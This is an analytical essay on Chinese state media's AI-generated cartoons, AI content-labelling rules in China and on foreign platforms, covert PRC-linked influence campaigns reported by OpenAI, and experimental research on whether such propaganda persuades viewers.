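Research on the Chinese platform Weibo reveals more about the stories told there than about their audience. For *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, Luo and Wang (2025) collected almost 3 million posts that 33,782 verified accounts published between January and early May 2022. They used software to reduce sentences to a subject, a verb and an object so that they could see who most often did what to whom. They then compared four events, including the Shanghai lockdown and the start of Russia's full-scale war in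 Ukraine.

The accounts acknowledged new cases and deaths in Shanghai, where residents could check official claims against their own lives, and stressed the help that was arriving. Most Chinese readers had no independent information about Ukraine, and there the accounts described a chain of causes from NATO to the Russian invasion and then to American sanctions. They also presented as fact the unverified claim that the United States was conducting biological experiments. In CCTV's Iran film, which is also about a distant war, the eagle's greed similarly leads to his attack and then to the cats' revenge. The study suggests that this kind of story is easier to tell about events viewers cannot check.

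Luo and Wang's study also gives an idea of how official stories circulate in China. The sample contained 2,670 government and media accounts, which published an average of 317 posts each. Another 31,112 celebrity accounts, including those of bloggers and video makers, produced 71% of all posts across every subject. Luo and Wang consider celebrities important in spreading state narratives because they often repost and comment on official material. But the study measured only what these accounts published, not how readers responded.

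To estimate the audience for the AI animations properly, researchers would first collect every video that an outlet posted over several months, including the ones nobody shared. They would then record each video's views after the same number of days and compare them with those of the outlet's ordinary videos. On Facebook, where China Daily claims most of its foreign followers, even collecting the videos is difficult. Facebook's owner, Meta, gives researchers a searchable archive, the Meta Content Library, but it excludes posts by page administrators in China. CeMAS counted 1,650 posts on the German-language pages and found none in the archive. It told Meta about the gap on 2 April 2026 and had received no reply by 20 April.

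## Are the videos labelled, and how do they differ from covert campaigns?

View counts don't measure what viewers knew about the videos. Someone watching one may not know that AI made the pictures, that a state outlet made the video, or which of its claims are true. A video can be clear about one of these things and still mislead viewers about another.

Words like "fake" and "disinformation" obscure the difference between satire and covert influence operations. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. Satire exaggerates to ridicule its target and relies on the audience to notice the exaggeration. A covert influence operation hides who is behind it, even if everything it posts is true.

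CCTV's Iran film discloses its use of AI. Andreas and colleagues describe the title card as a black screen with a vertical red title and an AI label, and the series is called "AI Strange Tales". The card comes after the opening shot of the glowing stone, so people who saw only a later excerpt would have missed it, but few of them would have mistaken a talking eagle in a crown for real footage. The source is just as clear on CCTV's own accounts. The film is weakest on accuracy, because it mixes real events with a forecast about the dollar and an easy way around the closed strait, and viewers cannot tell from an AI label which is which.

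### The cartoon with a real statistic

"A Fractured America", CGTN's 2024 series, was less open about AI. VOA reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in the upper left corner of the first episode and disappeared from later ones. CGTN described the series as "AI-animated" on one page for the first episode, but only as "animated" on a second page for that episode, *American workers in Tumult* (2024), and on the page for the third, *American dream or American mirage?* (2024). CGTN has not explained the change, which could have been deliberate or careless.

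The first episode's narrator also makes a checkable claim, describing 2023 as "a red-letter day for American workers", with over 453,000 of them "standing up, signs in hand". VOA, which the US government funds, called this a "fictional crisis".

CGTN's number is real. In early October 2023, AP's *Thousands of US workers are on strike today* reported that at least 453,000 workers had taken part in 312 strikes that year, citing Johnnie Kallas, the director of Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker. CGTN's number matches exactly, so the scriptwriters probably took it from the tracker or a news report.

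The figure was out of date and too low by the time CGTN released the episode in March 2024. The tracker's total for all of 2023 was about 539,000 workers, in 466 strikes and 4 lockouts, according to Newswise's *Labor Action Tracker annual report reveals number of striking US workers rose*. The official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2023* (2024), is 458,900.

| Count | Workers | What it covers |
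|---|---|---|
| CGTN's episode | "Over 453,000" | Strikes in 2023 |
| Labor Action Tracker, early October | At least 453,000 | 312 strikes so far that year |
| Labor Action Tracker, full year | About 539,000 | 466 strikes and 4 lockouts |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 458,900 | 33 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers that began in 2023 |

The official figure is close to CGTN's partly by chance. The bureau leaves out small strikes but includes people who could not work because a dispute had closed their workplace.

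CGTN's script misleads about time by putting most of a year's strikers into a single "day". Hollywood's actors, about 75,000 Kaiser Permanente health workers and 25,000 car workers were all on strike in the week of AP's report, but Hollywood's writers had already ended their five-month strike. The script also doesn't put the number of strikers in proportion. Even the tracker's higher total was only about one in 300 employed Americans, and four big disputes accounted for roughly 65% of it.

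Other parts of the scene have a factual basis. The narrator mentions strikes in hotel lobbies, and hotel workers in Southern California had walked out more than a hundred times that year, although they picketed outside. CGTN blamed inflation and inequality, and AP also linked the strikes to living costs and growing pay gaps. CGTN's broader claim, that the strikes were a direct response to structural flaws in a "financially-focused economy", is a political interpretation. VOA dismissed the part of the episode that was easiest to confirm instead of challenging that interpretation. If VOA meant only that the crowd on screen was invented, its criticism would apply to any cartoon.

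The first episode had an AI label and a known source, but it used a correct number in a misleading context. Restoring the label to the later episodes would not have helped viewers judge whether CGTN's account of America was fair.

### What Chinese law requires

China has tightened its labelling rules since CGTN made the series. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025.

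The rules create two kinds of label, according to the English translation of *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An "explicit" label is one people can see or hear. On a video, it must appear on the opening screen or beside the player, and the maker may add more in the middle or at the end. An "implicit" label is metadata, which is stored in the file but not shown on screen. It identifies the content as synthetic and records which service made it, along with a reference number. The regulators also encourage hidden watermarks, patterns in the picture or sound that software can detect.

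A separate compulsory technical standard, described in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets out the details. For example, a written label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

Responsibility for the labels falls on several parties:

- **AI services** must put hidden labels in the files they generate. They must also add visible labels to the kinds of content that an earlier regulation lists as liable to confuse or mislead the public.
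- **Platforms** must check uploaded files for hidden labels and put a notice beside synthetic content. If the hidden label is missing but the user declares the content as AI-made, the notice must warn that it may be synthetic. If there is no declaration either but the platform detects signs of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected.
- **Users** must declare AI-generated content when they publish it, and use the platform's labelling tool.
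- **App stores** must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials.

Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. But an AI service can supply a file without a visible label if the customer requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. A broadcaster could legally use this exception to get clips without visible labels for editing, as long as it labelled the finished film.

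Users' duty to label AI content has no exception for cartoons, satire or state media, so CCTV had to label its film when publishing it in China. Xinhua's "AI Cartoon" series discloses the use of AI in its title. Huanqiu's ten-second clips are less clearly labelled. Their credits only name an AI studio, though Douyin or Weibo may have shown a notice next to the clips.

These rules have much less force abroad. The measures do not specify whether a Chinese outlet must declare AI content when it posts on Facebook or YouTube. Beijing could still order its outlets to declare it, because the Party controls them and the CAC is also a Party office.

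Chinese regulators enforce their labelling rules at home. In February 2026 they disclosed their first major action against unlabelled AI content, which led to the removal of more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 posts (Li, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, 2026). In April they punished three platforms and some of the people responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) named the labelling requirements as one reason AI enforcement had intensified by October.

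A wider campaign against AI misuse produced much larger totals. Its second phase removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The first phase, which began in April, had removed more than 6 million items, according to HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). But the campaign covered false information, violence, impersonation and harm to children, so these totals do not measure missing labels. The cases the CAC published included accounts that impersonated public figures with swapped faces and voices. Xinhua's summary of these cases mentions no state outlet.

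### What foreign platforms label

The large foreign platforms have narrower AI disclosure rules. These focus on realistic content, because the platforms mainly want to stop people from mistaking synthetic footage for real footage. YouTube's rule, from March 2024, exempts animation and other clearly unrealistic scenes. CCTV's film therefore needs an AI label on Douyin but probably not on YouTube.

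The platforms treat the identity of the outlet separately. They change their policies often, so the table gives the main rules and when the platforms introduced them.

| Platform | AI content | State media |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic content (2024) | A notice under the video identifies publishers that receive government money (2018) |
| Facebook and Instagram | Users must disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio made with AI, and Meta adds an "AI info" label when it detects certain signals (2024) | A label identifies outlets under a government's editorial control (2020) |
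| TikTok | Creators must label realistic AI content (2023), and TikTok labels some files automatically (2024) | A label identifies state-affiliated accounts (2022, and in more countries from 2023) |
| X | A rule against deceptive media that could cause harm, with exceptions for most satire | None since April 2023, when X removed its "state-affiliated" labels |

YouTube bases its notice on funding, so it covers VOA as well as CGTN. Meta bases its label on who controls the editors, which is a better guide to an outlet's independence. TikTok went further in 2024, announcing that it would stop recommending state-affiliated accounts that try to reach foreign audiences on current affairs. Viewers who search for these accounts can still watch their videos.

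Platforms attach all of these state-media labels to accounts or publishers, not to videos. When someone shares a labelled Facebook post, the original post and its source normally stay attached. If the same person downloads the video and uploads it from a private account, the platform treats it as a new post by a private user, without the state-media label.

An AI label in the picture stays there when a video is reposted, unless someone crops the frame or cuts the scene. Metadata is easier to lose, because screen recording doesn't copy it and editing software or an upload may delete it. Meta and TikTok look for an international metadata format called Content Credentials, among other signals, while China's standard defines its own metadata fields. A system built to read one may not recognise the other.

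The copy of CCTV's film that became known abroad was a private user's repost on X, where even CCTV's own account would have had no state-media label. Viewers had to learn the source from the user's text, a reply or the film itself. X users can add explanations through Community Notes, which appear when enough contributors with different views rate them helpful. In November 2025, X introduced a feature that shows the country or region where an account is based. This can help expose a false identity, but it wouldn't identify CCTV as the maker of a film someone else posted.

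Someone could therefore watch the film without knowing that the Chinese state had made it, although CCTV had not hidden anything.

### Cartoons from hidden accounts

Covert campaigns hide who runs them. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Users in both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They used VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

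OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked for short English comments and pictures that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In one request, they supplied a real regional newspaper article and asked for comic strips based on it about prices in a grid operator's capacity auction, which pays power companies to be available when demand is high. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results with links to genuine news stories, while the users posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

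The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and political cartoons about American trade and technology policy. In one cartoon Trump swings a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future", and in another he saws apart the ladder he is standing on, according to Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). The users told ChatGPT to draw only Trump and to leave out China and Xi. They also wanted material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

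The second group went well beyond satire, generating comments with antisemitic tropes and harassing Chinese dissidents. The first group asked the model to insult Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

OpenAI's evidence about who was responsible comes mostly from what the users typed and uploaded. The first group asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection. OpenAI concluded that these users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In the second group, one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood the internet with coordinated comments. Other prompts included terms from China's police and security system. OpenAI judged that this group probably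 served the Party's interests but could not identify the institution behind it.

The evidence is weaker for a third set of accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's models had not written any of those posts. The company linked the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they reposted its material and because accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. They were also new and had few or no followers. This pattern makes coordination likely, but it does not show who directed it.

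Outsiders cannot check most of this, because only OpenAI can see the full conversations. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, since it needs data centres and was the target of the false claims about user data. However, X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the shared post independently of OpenAI's assessment, which gives some outside support to the view that they were fake.

Neither operation seems to have reached many people. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads, meaning that the posts stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most posts had little or no visible engagement. CCTV's film had a million views on X alone, although nobody has shown that it changed more people's minds.

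OpenAI could see only operations that used its own models. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), described Chinese "cyber special operations", and in June OpenAI noted that this strategy emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers. More successful campaigns could therefore exist that OpenAI could not see.

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China". It added that Beijing was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". The embassy did not address the prompts or the accounts.

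TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that the facts used in the data-centre campaign were true. OpenAI described the public debate as legitimate. The campaign deceived people about who was speaking. A contractor who invents an American parent to complain about an electricity bill has different motives from a real parent, even if both quote the same price.

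| Example | Is the use of AI disclosed? | Is the state's role disclosed? | Are the factual claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV's film on its own account | Yes | Yes | Some are, but the ending is speculative |
| The subtitled copy on X | Yes, if the title card is still there | Only if the user or the film identifies CCTV | The same as in the original |
| "A Fractured America", episode one | Yes | Yes, on CGTN's accounts | The strike figure is real but misleadingly presented |
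| Covert comics about data centres | OpenAI mentions no label | No, the accounts posed as Americans | They drew on real news about electricity prices |
| Posts about stolen ChatGPT data | OpenAI's models did not write them | No, the accounts posed as ordinary users | No |

### Political speech or one campaign?

Some people would treat the open videos as ordinary political speech, since cartoonists everywhere mock foreign leaders, leave out inconvenient facts and draw countries as greedy animals. An American who knows that Xinhua made a song about Greenland can discount it, enjoy it or agree with it. Many people who share these videos are private citizens with their own reasons for disliking Trump or the Iran war, and a platform that removed the videos would silence them as well as Beijing.

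American law strongly supports this view. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The case began with a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. The Court later allowed the government to keep using the legal term "political propaganda" for certain foreign films. Americans therefore have a right to receive such material, and the government has some room to label it.

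The opposing argument is that judging the videos one at a time misses their purpose. The Party directs the outlets and sets the political line, so a Xinhua editor, unlike a newspaper cartoonist, cannot attack their own government. On this view, the videos are all parts of one long state campaign, even if individual jokes have merit.

Research on the *People's Daily* supports part of this argument. Carothers analysed 1,776 of the newspaper's editorials about America from 2004 to 2023 for the Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*. Three themes recurred: America is a dangerous power that wants to dominate others, its moral and social values are poor, and it is in decline. The newspaper pushed all three harder from about 2018. CCTV's eagle fits the first theme, and "A Fractured America" fits the other two.

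The covert accounts used similar material. According to OpenAI, "Tech and Tariffs" accused the United States of "hegemonism" and of betraying its allies for profit. Its instruction to leave out China also resembles CCTV's choice to tell a story about the Gulf with no character representing China.

A shared message does not prove joint management, however. Anyone who reads the *People's Daily* can copy its themes, and a contractor who wants to please a provincial client has good reason to. OpenAI attributed the first operation to a private company and could not identify the institution behind the second. It did not connect either to CCTV, CGTN, Xinhua or China Daily. The editorials also come from a single newspaper and were all published before most of the AI animations appeared.

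Carothers advised American policymakers against dismissing such messages as "just propaganda", because they draw on real events and negative feelings people already have. He also argued that the messages serve the Party at home, so some of this rhetoric would continue even if relations with Washington improved. These are good reasons to study the videos together and answer their accurate criticisms, but they don't make an openly published cartoon a covert operation.

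Some accounts fall between the two. "China Says" doesn't mention its official ties, so its followers on X may take it for an independent source even when its posts are accurate. The subtitled copy of CCTV's film would also fall between the two if CCTV had secretly arranged for the X user to post it, because the private account would then be hiding the state's role, even with the same AI label and story. AP reported no sign of such an arrangement.

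## Do the videos change what viewers think?

Shi Anbin, Wang Zichen and Andrew Chubb all told AP that China's new videos have an appeal that older propaganda lacked. These are informed judgements, but no published experiment appears to have tested CCTV's Iran film or any of the other AI animations, so the best evidence comes from studies of similar material.

Shi, who directs Tsinghua University's Israel Epstein Center for Global Media and Communications, described AI "infotainment" as a way to engage a "global Gen Z audience", The Star reported. Researchers could test his prediction that it will work better on young people.

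Wang, of the Center for China & Globalization, argued that the videos spread partly because their message is gaining appeal. But his only evidence for that appeal seems to be that the videos spread. They could also spread because they are funny, because people who already agree with the message share them, or because critics do.

Chubb, of Lancaster University, said the Iran film hardly seemed like propaganda. That could make it more persuasive, because people often start thinking of counterarguments when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and they tend to do so less when a story absorbs them. Chubb did not say that the film had changed anyone's opinion of the war.

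### Four kinds of success

A political video can succeed in several ways that are easy to confuse. It might persuade an opponent, such as an American who supported the strikes on Iran. Or it might only please people who already regard the United States as a bully, and who enjoy and share the video but keep the same opinion, perhaps a little more firmly.

Lowering opinion of the United States and raising opinion of China are separate effects. CCTV's film has no Chinese character, so a viewer could finish it with a worse view of Washington and the same view of Beijing. Most experiments on Chinese state media focus on opinion of China, but most of the animations are about the United States, so even a very good study may miss the effect these videos are most likely to have.

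### Good news about China in 19 countries

The largest effects come from a 2022 experiment by Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and four colleagues, which a member of the team described in The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024). The researchers surveyed 6,276 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and the United Kingdom but not the United States. They randomly assigned people to watch two Chinese government videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature videos, then asked them to choose between the two countries' political and economic models.

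| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese and one American | 32% | 40% |

A rise of 38 percentage points is very large for two videos, and both were clearly labeled with their source. But participants answered right after watching, when the case for China was fresh in their minds. They also had to choose between two countries, so a modest change of opinion could change their answer.

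In *Chinese State Media Abroad*, an analysis for an American think tank, Mazzocco (2023) suggested another reason for the size of the effect. Most people preferred the American models to begin with, which left China's ratings a lot of room to rise. Two American videos raised support for the US political model by only 8 points. Many participants also knew little about China, and 43% of the group that watched nature videos believed it had a democratic political system.

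The Chinese videos were mostly good news about falling poverty, new infrastructure and a government that responds to people's needs. They worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. They also lowered viewers' ratings of how well the American system performs, even though they promoted China's own record. CCTV took the opposite approach in the Iran film by attacking the United States, and the experiment cannot show whether that would work as well.

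### A backlash in the United States

Incerti and colleagues found a very different result among Americans who used their copy of TikTok. They randomly assigned participants to watch clips from state media, clips from pro-China influencers, or non-political videos for comparison. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video in full, while the rest could skip.

After four minutes, participants rated China on a four-point scale. Among those who could skip, the state media group rated China 0.09 points lower than the comparison group, or about 3% of the scale's range. The influencer group rated it 0.21 points higher. Among those who could not skip, the estimated effect of state media was the same, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. The influencers' videos still raised ratings by 0.17 points.

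People who saw the clips felt more upset and less inspired, and their views of China's economy, politics and culture barely changed. The researchers had expected state media to improve opinion of China. Neither kind of video affected how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen, where the army crushed protests in 1989.

The researchers also estimated which videos did the most damage. These included the Chinese Foreign Ministry's response to Trump's tariffs, an accusation of American espionage, coverage of protests against Trump, and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. This suggests that Americans may react badly to criticism of their country from a Chinese state outlet. But the video with the worst score showed a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road. Participants saw several clips in the same session, so each video's score may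 partly reflect the others.

One of the influencers' most successful videos is closer to the animations. In it, a Chinese influencer sits in a Starbucks in China, imitates Trump and eats a persimmon cake. People who received this video rated China about 0.27 points higher than the comparison group. This is only one clip, and its result has the same statistical problem as the others, but it suggests that making fun of Trump does not automatically backfire. Viewers may accept a friendly joke from an individual more easily than a complaint from a ministry.

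The experiment could not separate the effect of the message from the effect of the messenger, so its results are hard to apply to CCTV's film. On the broadcaster's own account, the film is state media criticising the United States, the kind of content that did badly in the experiment. The copy that spread on X had a private user's name on it and may have felt more like an influencer's post. Either way, the film could succeed even if it lowered viewers' ratings of China, because an American could resent CCTV for making it and still conclude that the war was a mistake.

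The two experiments had conflicting results, although Mattingly and Incerti worked on both. Their audiences, videos and questions were all different. In *How Propaganda Techniques Leverage Their Advantages*, Min and Luqiu tested Chinese international propaganda on Americans and South Koreans and found that its effect depended on the audience's nationality. How credible people found the message also played an important part. A result from Nairobi may therefore be a poor guide to viewers in Ohio, and vice versa.

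### Supporters, opponents and viewers in China

The clearest evidence on who changes their mind comes from Taiwan. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, studied the *China Times*, a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in mainland China. In the weeks before the January 2020 election, Kao paid voters to read the outlet's political news on a special website, sent them daily reminders and tracked their browsing. A comparison group read its entertainment news instead.

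Beijing's preferred candidate was Han Kuo-yu, who favoured closer ties with the mainland. Among participants who had not planned to vote for him, 15.9% shifted measurably toward him after two weeks of political news. Most of the change came from people without a party and people already friendly to Beijing. Among people who distrusted Beijing, any effect on attitudes tended to be in the opposite direction.

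Kao argues that many friendly voters had doubts about Han, an unconventional populist, and that the coverage resolved those doubts. Pleasing supporters can therefore matter politically if some of them are still undecided. The effect has limits, though, since Han lost with 38.6% of the vote. Two weeks of election news from a familiar local outlet is also a much stronger treatment than five minutes of animation about cats and an eagle.

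CCTV's main audience was in China. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) tested real nationalist videos on more than 6,800 people there. The videos came from television dramas, newscasts and posts by state-backed social media accounts, so this study is the closest to the Iran film's original setting. Viewers became angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and some of that hostility remained about a week later. The videos did not improve viewers' opinion of the Chinese government's performance.

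If CCTV's film works the same way, it could make Chinese viewers angrier at the United States but no happier with their own leaders. That would only partly support W.A. Figueroa's view that such films also convey to people in China that their country is doing well. But the film's peaceful ending and talking animals might make viewers less angry than a war drama with human heroes would.

Shi's prediction about young people has mixed support. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment with Millennial and Gen Z adults during the 2024 American elections. The researchers encouraged some participants to follow progressive video creators and others to follow creators who avoid politics. Some participants could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes, held every two weeks, about the creators' non-political content. Those offered this incentive to follow the progressive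 creators became more politically engaged and moved left on policy.

Video can therefore influence young adults, at least when they follow the same people for months and researchers pay them to watch attentively. A foreign state outlet has neither advantage. In Incerti and colleagues' experiment, the effect of Chinese content differed little by age, although younger people skipped it sooner. Shi may still be right about AI cartoons, because neither study tested them.

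### Does AI make propaganda more persuasive?

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer for written articles. Its December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults used six short articles from covert campaigns with probable links to Iran or Russia. GPT-3, an old OpenAI language model, wrote new articles on the same subjects. Most of the claims were hostile to the United States, such as that it had attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.

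Each participant read articles on two subjects and gave an opinion on the other four without reading about them. The unread subjects served as the comparison.

| What people read on the subject | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles, with improved instructions | 52.7% |

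Without help, the AI persuaded readers almost as well as the original propagandists, and it did better when people improved its instructions and picked the best result. Studios do something similar when they generate many clips of an eagle and keep a few. But agreeing with one claim just after reading about it is a much smaller change than coming to dislike the country it accuses. The articles also looked like ordinary news, while CCTV's film clearly does not.

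*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that pretended to be an American news outlet. The site copied articles from other sites until September 2023, then began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change.

Articles that DC Weekly published before and after it switched to AI made people more likely to agree with their main claims. The AI versions were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and people found the website equally credible. The clearest change was in quantity. After the switch, DC Weekly published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. The site changed its sources and subjects at the same time, so AI may not explain all of the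 increase.

This supports Lindsay Gorman's view that AI mattered to CGTN's 2024 series because it let the network produce more. More videos could have a larger total effect even if each is no more persuasive than a hand-drawn cartoon. But the effects of repeated exposure do not always accumulate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert AI persuasion barely changed people's political views.

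### Labels, warnings and jokes

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no sign that AI labels make people more sceptical of written arguments. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human expert had, and named no author for the rest. The messages changed support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

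The researchers chose subjects on which few people had strong opinions, and they corrected the factual errors in the messages. People have stronger views on the Iran war, and the label "expert AI model" may sound like a recommendation. An AI label on a cartoon is even less likely to change anything, because viewers already know that a crowned eagle is not real. Learning that CCTV made the cartoon could matter much more. The videos in the 19-country experiment persuaded people despite their source labels, but no group saw the same videos without labels, so the experiment could not measure the labels' effect.

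Video can also influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake, a realistic fake created with AI, in which an invented local official admits to taking a bribe. They made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3.

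In the second of three experiments, with 275 people, the average was 2.14 for those who saw the deepfake without a warning. It fell to 0.62 among those who had learned beforehand that the video was a deepfake. A comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession, and averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence:

(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

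The remaining influence is surprising, because a fake confession is no evidence of guilt. However, the official and his crime were fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a similar warning about a fake witness who accuses someone else of a crime, and found that adding reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

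A satirical cartoon does not depend on viewers mistaking it for evidence. Most earlier experiments on deepfake warnings used an already public satirical video, but Clark and Lewandowsky doubted that reactions to satire carry over to serious fakes. Likewise, findings about serious fakes may not apply to satire. Humour may also both help and hinder persuasion, because people argue less with a joke but can dismiss it as only a joke. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger when a state broadcaster jokes about a real war.

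Each study resembles an encounter with one of the animations in some respects and differs from it in others.

| Study | What it shares with the animations | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 19-country experiment (The Diplomat) | Chinese government video, worldwide audience | People had to watch praise of China and answered at once |
| TikTok copy (Incerti and colleagues) | State media clips that most people could skip | A fixed four-minute session, and participants knew they might see Chinese government content |
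| Taiwan field experiment (Kao) | A message that favours Beijing, read at home | Paid reading of local news for two weeks |
| Experiments in China (Mattingly and Yao) | Emotional, nationalist video for a Chinese audience | The researchers chose the clips |
| AI-written propaganda (Goldstein and colleagues) | Mostly hostile claims about the United States | Text that looked like news, with the source hidden |
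| DC Weekly (Wack and colleagues) | A real propaganda outlet that adopted AI | Text about Ukraine, from a site that posed as American |
| AI labels (Gallegos and colleagues) | Content that people knew came from AI | Factual text on little-known policies |
| Deepfake warnings (Clark and Lewandowsky) | Video that people knew was artificial | A realistic confession by an invented person |

Experiments that make people watch a whole clip and then question them probably overstate its effect. Many people who see a funny clip in their feed watch a few seconds and move on. Nobody asks for their opinion, and they may see a hundred other clips by the next day. Experiments could also understate the effect, because a laboratory leaves out the friend who shared the clip and the jokes in the comments.

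### What opinion polls can and cannot show

Polls about the two countries can be a misleading measure of the videos' influence. Beijing set aside $6.6 billion for foreign state media in 2009, according to Incerti and colleagues, yet Mazzocco describes research showing that global opinion of China worsened between 2005 and 2018. Opinion could have fallen further without that money.

In 2025 opinion moved in China's favour. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries between January and April. In ten rich countries it polls regularly, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 51% to 35% in a year, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 23% to 32%. CGTN's "A Fractured America" was already out, but the Greenland songs, the caged birds and the Iran film came later. Trump's return to office in January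 and his tariff threats against several allies are a far more likely reason for such a quick change than the videos.

Another poll shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of a video mocking it. The Democracy Perception Index surveyed people in 100 countries from 9 to 23 April 2025. Its net rating for a country is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Over the previous year, the rating for the United States had fallen from +22 to −5, while China's had risen from +5 to +14. When the survey began, Trump's tariffs and the Chinese videos mocking them were both about a week old. Respondents who disliked the United States might have seen the video of the robot destroying itself, but they had almost certainly heard about the tariffs.

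A change in viewers' opinions in 2026 would be even harder to interpret. Maduro's capture, the threats to Greenland and the start of the Iran war all came within about two months. State media made videos about each event, so any effect of the videos would have coincided with the effect of the events themselves.

Polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of one film. Suppose that all of the million views on X came from different American adults, and that the film turned one in ten of them against their government's policy. That would be 100,000 people, or about 0.04% of the roughly 270 million adults in the country. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of around three percentage points, some 80 times as large.

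Comparing people who watched the film with people who did not would not show whether it changed viewers' minds, because those who chose to watch a film about a greedy eagle may have already disliked the United States.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of AI

A better test would randomly assign people to watch one of four things, each about five minutes long:

- **CCTV's film**, with subtitles in the viewer's language
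- **A conventional animation** with the same script, characters and scenes
- **A news report** that makes the same points about the war without animals or jokes
- **An AI animation** with no political content

Comparing the film with the non-political animation would show its total effect. Comparing it with the news report would show whether the fable is more persuasive than a plain account. Only the comparison with the conventional animation would isolate the effect of AI, and artists would have to make that animation as attractive as the film. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI video and what they intend to share, is a useful model. It matched 21 AI-generated videos with human-made ones on the same topics, after testing candidate videos on 100 people.

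The two animations might well have nearly the same effect, because AI's main advantages are speed and low cost. A second part of the experiment should therefore vary quantity, with some participants seeing one political cartoon in their feed over a month and others seeing ten. If ten cartoons had a much larger effect than one, cheap production would matter even if AI pictures were no more persuasive than drawings.

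The researchers would also need to vary the name on the account. Half of each group would see CCTV as the source, and the other half a private user, as on X. The researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

What people prefer to watch also matters. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people CGTN persuaded most were the least likely to choose to watch it. *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan media, introduced a design that accounts for this by combining free choice with forced exposure. Everyone first says what they would like to watch. The researchers then let some people choose and randomly assign videos to the rest. By comparing people with the same preferences, they can estimate the effect on those who would choose to watch the eagle animation separately from the effect on those who would avoid it.

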